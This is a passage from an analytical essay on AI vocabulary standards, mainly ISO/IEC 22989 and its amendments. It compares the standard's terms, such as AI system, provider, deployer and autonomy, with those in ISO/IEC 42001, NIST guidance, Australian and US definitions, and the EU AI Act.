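The amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 is much smaller. The European edition of the draft, ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), has five pages, compared with twelve for the other amendment, and the covers, copyright notice and foreword take up most of the five. DIN (2025) summarises the change in one sentence, as adding the topic of generative AI. It is unclear whether the amendment alters the pipeline, but the remaining page or two leaves little room for a new one.

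Neither amendment appears to have met its publication date of 26 October 2026. In May 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 at the close of voting. ISO (2026) included neither in its August bulletin among the final drafts that JTC 1 had put to a vote in July, though the amendments could have skipped that vote. But the catalogue entry for the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date, as does the entry for the shorter amendment. No later text is public, so it is unclear whether the national bodies' comments have changed any of the wording.

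The second amendments are further behind. Their public titles, "Amendment 2", don't state a subject. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the one to ISO/IEC 23053 as a newly registered project, which comes before the committee draft stage. WG 1 took on both second amendments about three weeks before voting on the first amendments closed.

### Amendments or a new edition

The best argument for amendments is that they leave the existing text unchanged. With a new edition, every national body could reopen debate on the entry for "AI system", which was hard to agree on. The draft's new definitions build on that entry without changing it, so standards that already cite it are unaffected.

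Amendments have not been quick, though. SC 42 gave these two 36 months, the same period it set in October 2024 for an entire new standard on AI-enhanced nudging. Amendments also spread the vocabulary across several documents. To understand "large language model", a reader will need the amendment for that term and the 2022 text for "machine learning model", and a second amendment would add a third document. An amendment that only adds material also leaves older problems uncorrected, such as the two uses of "validation".

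A third option is to divide the vocabulary into parts that committees can revise at different speeds. JTC 1 (2025) approved a revision that splits the older vocabulary, ISO/IEC 2382, into 22 parts. SC 42 had considered a smaller split in April 2024, when it asked for a twelve-week ballot on a healthcare part, ISO/IEC 22989-2, and supported Eric Sutherland of the OECD as its editor. SC 42's October 2024 resolutions do not mention the proposal, and it is unclear whether the ballot succeeded.

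Medical researchers often use "validation" to mean testing a finished model on new patients, which machine learning engineers would call testing. A healthcare part could explain the difference, but it could also add to the confusion by giving "validation" a second official definition.

The systematic review in 2027, when national bodies decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw ISO/IEC 22989, is the natural time to choose between amending the standard and writing a new edition. If it opens in July, five years after publication, the experts' own review was due around January 2026. Any findings are probably in WG 1's closed working papers. Amending was a reasonable way to add generative AI while the 2022 text was still new. By 2027, with two amendments to merge and faults in the older text to correct, a new edition would be better, even if it led to another argument about how to define "AI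 system".

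## How later standards and laws use the terms

A new edition of ISO/IEC 22989 would affect many documents outside WG 1. Some standards cite it as a normative reference, meaning readers need it to apply those standards. Government agencies have adapted its wording, and the European Union has written a different definition into law.

### Standards that depend on the vocabulary

One of these is ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), which Janczarski edited. It itself defines 26 terms, including "risk" and "audit", but not "AI system". It refers the reader to ISO/IEC 22989 for that term, so every requirement that mentions an AI system depends on WG 1's definition there.

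The reference is dated, so only the 2022 edition applies. If a later edition limited "AI system" to software that learns from data, a hospital that manages an expert system under ISO/IEC 42001 would be unaffected until SC 42 updated the reference. The hospital could then drop the expert system from its risk assessments and still conform, even though the wording of the requirements had not changed. With an undated reference, the new definition would apply as soon as the new edition came out.

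Because ISO/IEC 42001 uses a dated reference to ISO/IEC 22989:2022, later amendments to that standard don't automatically apply. When the first amendment comes out, "generative AI system" will not automatically become a term in ISO/IEC 42001. This disadvantage matters little for now, since a chatbot is already an AI system under the 2022 definition.

National editions add another step to updates. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC 42001, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), replaces the reference to ISO/IEC 22989 with a reference to India's own identical edition. The Bureau would have to update that edition too.

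A standard can normatively reference another and still not use its terms as defined. WG 1 defined AI as a field of research and development, but ISO/IEC 42001 describes impact assessments for products or services "utilizing artificial intelligence", which under that definition would mean utilising a field of research and development. Readers are unlikely to misunderstand the phrase, and WG 1 made the same slip in some of its own entries.

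At least one more SC 42 standard, besides ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 23894, overlaps with the vocabulary. The final draft of ISO/IEC 5339, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for AI applications* (2023), has its own subclause on AI stakeholders. WG 4 wrote it, so WG 1 could not rename a stakeholder role without creating work for another working group.

Committees in other fields also cite the vocabulary. DIN lists three documents that refer to the German edition: ISO/IEC 23053, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery, and a specification for benchmarking quantum computers.

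### Providers, producers and deployers

ISO/IEC 22989 classifies organisations and people by their relationship to an AI system. An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI systems. An AI provider supplies these products or services, or a platform for them. An AI customer uses the products or services or passes them on to users. An AI partner supplies a related service, such as data or an audit. An AI subject is someone the system affects.

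The EU's AI Act classifies those who develop or use AI systems by legal responsibility. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

Suppose a software firm in Lyon trains a program that ranks job applicants. The firm sells the program to a supermarket chain and also uses it for its own hiring.

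| Who | Role in ISO/IEC 22989 | Role in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, as it trains and tests the program | AI producer | Provider, because it also sells the program under its own name |
| The firm, as it sells the program | AI provider | Provider |
| The firm, as it ranks its own applicants | Arguably AI customer | Deployer as well as provider |
| The supermarket chain | AI customer | Deployer |
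| An agency that supplied old applications as training data | AI partner | Usually none |
| The applicants | AI subjects | Affected persons |

One organisation can have several roles under either scheme. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, notes this about ISO/IEC 22989, and Steptoe says that under the Act an organisation must assess its role separately for each system.

The schemes differ more if the supermarket chain orders a custom program and introduces it under its own name. In the vocabulary, the firm is still a producer and the chain a customer, but under the Act the chain becomes the provider. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that a developer who neither markets a system nor puts it into service may have no role under the Act, and therefore no obligations. A chain that thought of itself as only a customer could overlook most of its legal duties, which are heavy because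 the Act treats ranking job applicants as a high-risk use.

"Deployer" is the most confusing of these words. ISO/IEC 42001 lists "AI deployers" among the producers, next to developers and testers, which suggests that they install the system. In the Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses it. *Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives a third meaning, in which a deployer "supplies or uses" an AI system to provide a product or service. By that definition, both the firm and the supermarket chain could be deployers.

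### Borrowed wording in the United States and Australia

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide, describes AI systems as engineered or machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy. For a given set of objectives, they can generate predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. NIST says it adapted this definition from the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989:2022.

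This is accurate, but most of the wording comes from the OECD, including the list of outputs, the influence on environments and the word "autonomy". The clearest borrowing from WG 1 is the word "engineered". NIST dropped "human-defined" before "objectives", although both of its sources had it.

The word "engineered" also appears in a 2024 California law, AB 2885, which begins its definition of AI with "an engineered or machine-based system" and continues with wording close to the OECD's 2023 revision. The phrase probably came from NIST, whose framework cites ISO/IEC 22989 by number, so "engineered" may have originated with WG 1. The California law, the US federal definition of AI and the EU's AI Act do not cite the standard.

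The framework remains in use, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction does not concern the definition of an AI system, but a later order changed the name of the technology.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording and still refers to "human-defined objectives". In a federal document, the term can therefore cover an ordinary spam filter, although most people in the field use it for a system that surpasses human abilities.

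Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), so a draft was due in late November. NIST (2026) published a draft terminology of attacks on machine learning that refers to "SI systems". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

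Australia's glossary credits "ISO", without a standard number, for its definition of AI as research and development of AI systems, but takes its definition of "AI system" from the OECD. WG 1 wrote ISO's definitions of the two terms to work together, so ISO's definition of AI covers a slightly different field when paired with the OECD's definition of "AI system".

The glossary also credits ISO for "general-purpose AI", which it defines as a type of AI system that addresses a broad range of tasks and uses, including uses that its developers did not intend. The entry for WG 1's nearest term, "general AI", requires "a satisfactory level of performance" and does not mention unintended uses. A reader who relied on the credit to ISO could wrongly attribute the glossary's definition to WG 1.

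### The definition in the AI Act

The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU adopted most of the new wording in the AI Act the following year. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, its design allows for varying levels of autonomy, and it may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input how to produce outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives", and these outputs can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. The Act gives the same four examples of outputs as the Commission's 2021 proposal.

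The Commission published guidelines on this definition in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines treat adaptiveness as optional, because the Act says only that a system "may" have it.

The requirement that a system **infers** is the main limit on the Act's scope, and WG 1's definition has no equivalent. According to the Act's preamble, inference includes producing outputs and deriving models from data, and goes beyond basic data processing. The preamble also excludes systems that only follow rules defined solely by people.

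The shopkeeper's sales spreadsheet is therefore not an AI system under the Act. Fitting a straight line to two years of sales would have made it one under the 2021 proposal, but probably would not under the Act, because the guidelines exclude simple statistical predictors and some uses of linear regression. The spam filter still qualifies because it applies a model learned from data.

The doctor's two hundred rules are harder to classify. The guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, but a program that only looks up a matching rule could fall under the preamble's exclusion. The classification probably depends on whether the program combines rules to reach a conclusion that no single rule contains.

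WG 1's definition of "inference" covers any reasoning from known premises to a conclusion, and the premises can be raw data or a model. Estimating next month's sales from last month's sales and a growth rate could therefore count as inference. The definition would not help a court interpret "infers" in the Act, because under it the word would exclude very little.

The Act uses "autonomy" as the OECD does, for what WG 1 calls automation. WG 1 reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goals, and very few can. An engineer who read the Act in that stricter sense could wrongly conclude that it doesn't cover the firm's ranking program.

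WG 1's definition requires objectives that people have defined. The Act covers both explicit and implicit objectives, including those that a system acquires from data without anyone writing them down. If a video service trains its recommender to increase viewing time, the recommender might learn to favour videos that make people angry, even though nobody chose that as an objective.

The recommender still fits WG 1's definition if we count the objective that people did set, longer viewing time. This approach works in most cases, and the two definitions then give the same result. But the Act's wording is safer for a law, because a company cannot escape it by arguing that nobody defined the objective its system was pursuing. Systems with objectives that nobody defined are among those a regulator would most want to examine.

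### General-purpose and foundation models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

WG 1's draft definition of "foundation model" is looser than the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, because all the tasks can be in one domain. A model that handles only medical images could therefore be a foundation model without being a general-purpose model. A large language model that a company has used only for internal research could also be a foundation model, but the Act's definition would not yet cover it.

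In July 2025 the Commission proposed a rough test under which a model counts as general-purpose under the Act if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Engineers often estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens took 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just above the threshold.

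The result for that model would differ under Australia's glossary, which takes its definition of "foundation model" from a US executive order and requires "at least tens of billions of parameters". WG 1's draft has no threshold, so a company cannot use it to check whether a borderline model qualifies.

### Why European adoption does not give legal protection

Europe adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in June 2023 "without any modification", and adopted ISO/IEC 23053 the same way on the same day. National bodies in 34 countries had until December 2023 to adopt both standards and withdraw any conflicting national ones. JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, took over the vocabulary, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023).

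The letters "EN" before the number do not make either document a harmonised standard. Under the Act, a company gets a presumption of conformity only from a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the legal requirements it covers. Europe adopted the two documents a year before the Act became law. They also contain little that a company could conform to. For example, the firm in Lyon could use the word "accuracy" correctly without showing that its ranking program is accurate.

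JTC 21 is writing other standards specifically for the Act. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. It is unclear how far this and the other drafts had progressed by late 2026, or whether they all take their terms from the Act.

They should use the Act's definition of an AI system. WG 1's definition is broader in most respects, which would only make a company do more than the law requires. But its phrase "human-defined objectives" could be narrower in an unusual case, and a company could then follow the standard fully and still leave out a system that the Act covers.

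### One vocabulary or many

The best argument for a single international vocabulary is that AI companies sell the same product in many countries. If a regulator in Paris and an auditor in India used the same terms, the firm in Lyon could describe its program once for both. At present it has to check what "deployer" means in each document. Small firms would gain the most, since they can rarely pay lawyers to compare definitions.

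ISO/IEC 22989 is a realistic source of terms for later standards and laws because ISO provides it for free. The European edition is for sale, however, so a buyer may pay for a text that ISO gives away. The European edition of ISO/IEC 23053 is also for sale, and ISO probably charges for its own edition. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. That reasoning does not obviously extend to a vocabulary that is not part of EU law.

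The case for having legislators set the definitions is that a legal definition determines who has duties and who can be fined. Voters can remove legislators, and courts can interpret the laws they write. WG 1's working papers are mostly closed, and four of the people who led its work had worked for Microsoft or IBM. Even if they acted impartially, a parliament should not let such a group decide which companies a law covers. Legislators also need to be able to change a definition without waiting for a committee that takes three years to amend a standard.

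Legislators and governments sometimes choose terms poorly. The Commission's first list of techniques covered much ordinary software, and the US order gave a familiar technology a name that already meant something else. The OECD definition partly solves this problem, because governments agree on it and can then write it into their own laws. The EU has done this, but the US federal statute still uses the older version of the definition.

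On balance, legislators should define the terms that set the scope of a law, such as "AI system" and "provider", and leave technical terms such as "training data" to WG 1. Few voters have a stake in how engineers distinguish validation data from test data, but engineers in different countries need to agree on the distinction. WG 1 could also add notes to its entries where a major law uses the same word differently, starting with "autonomy".
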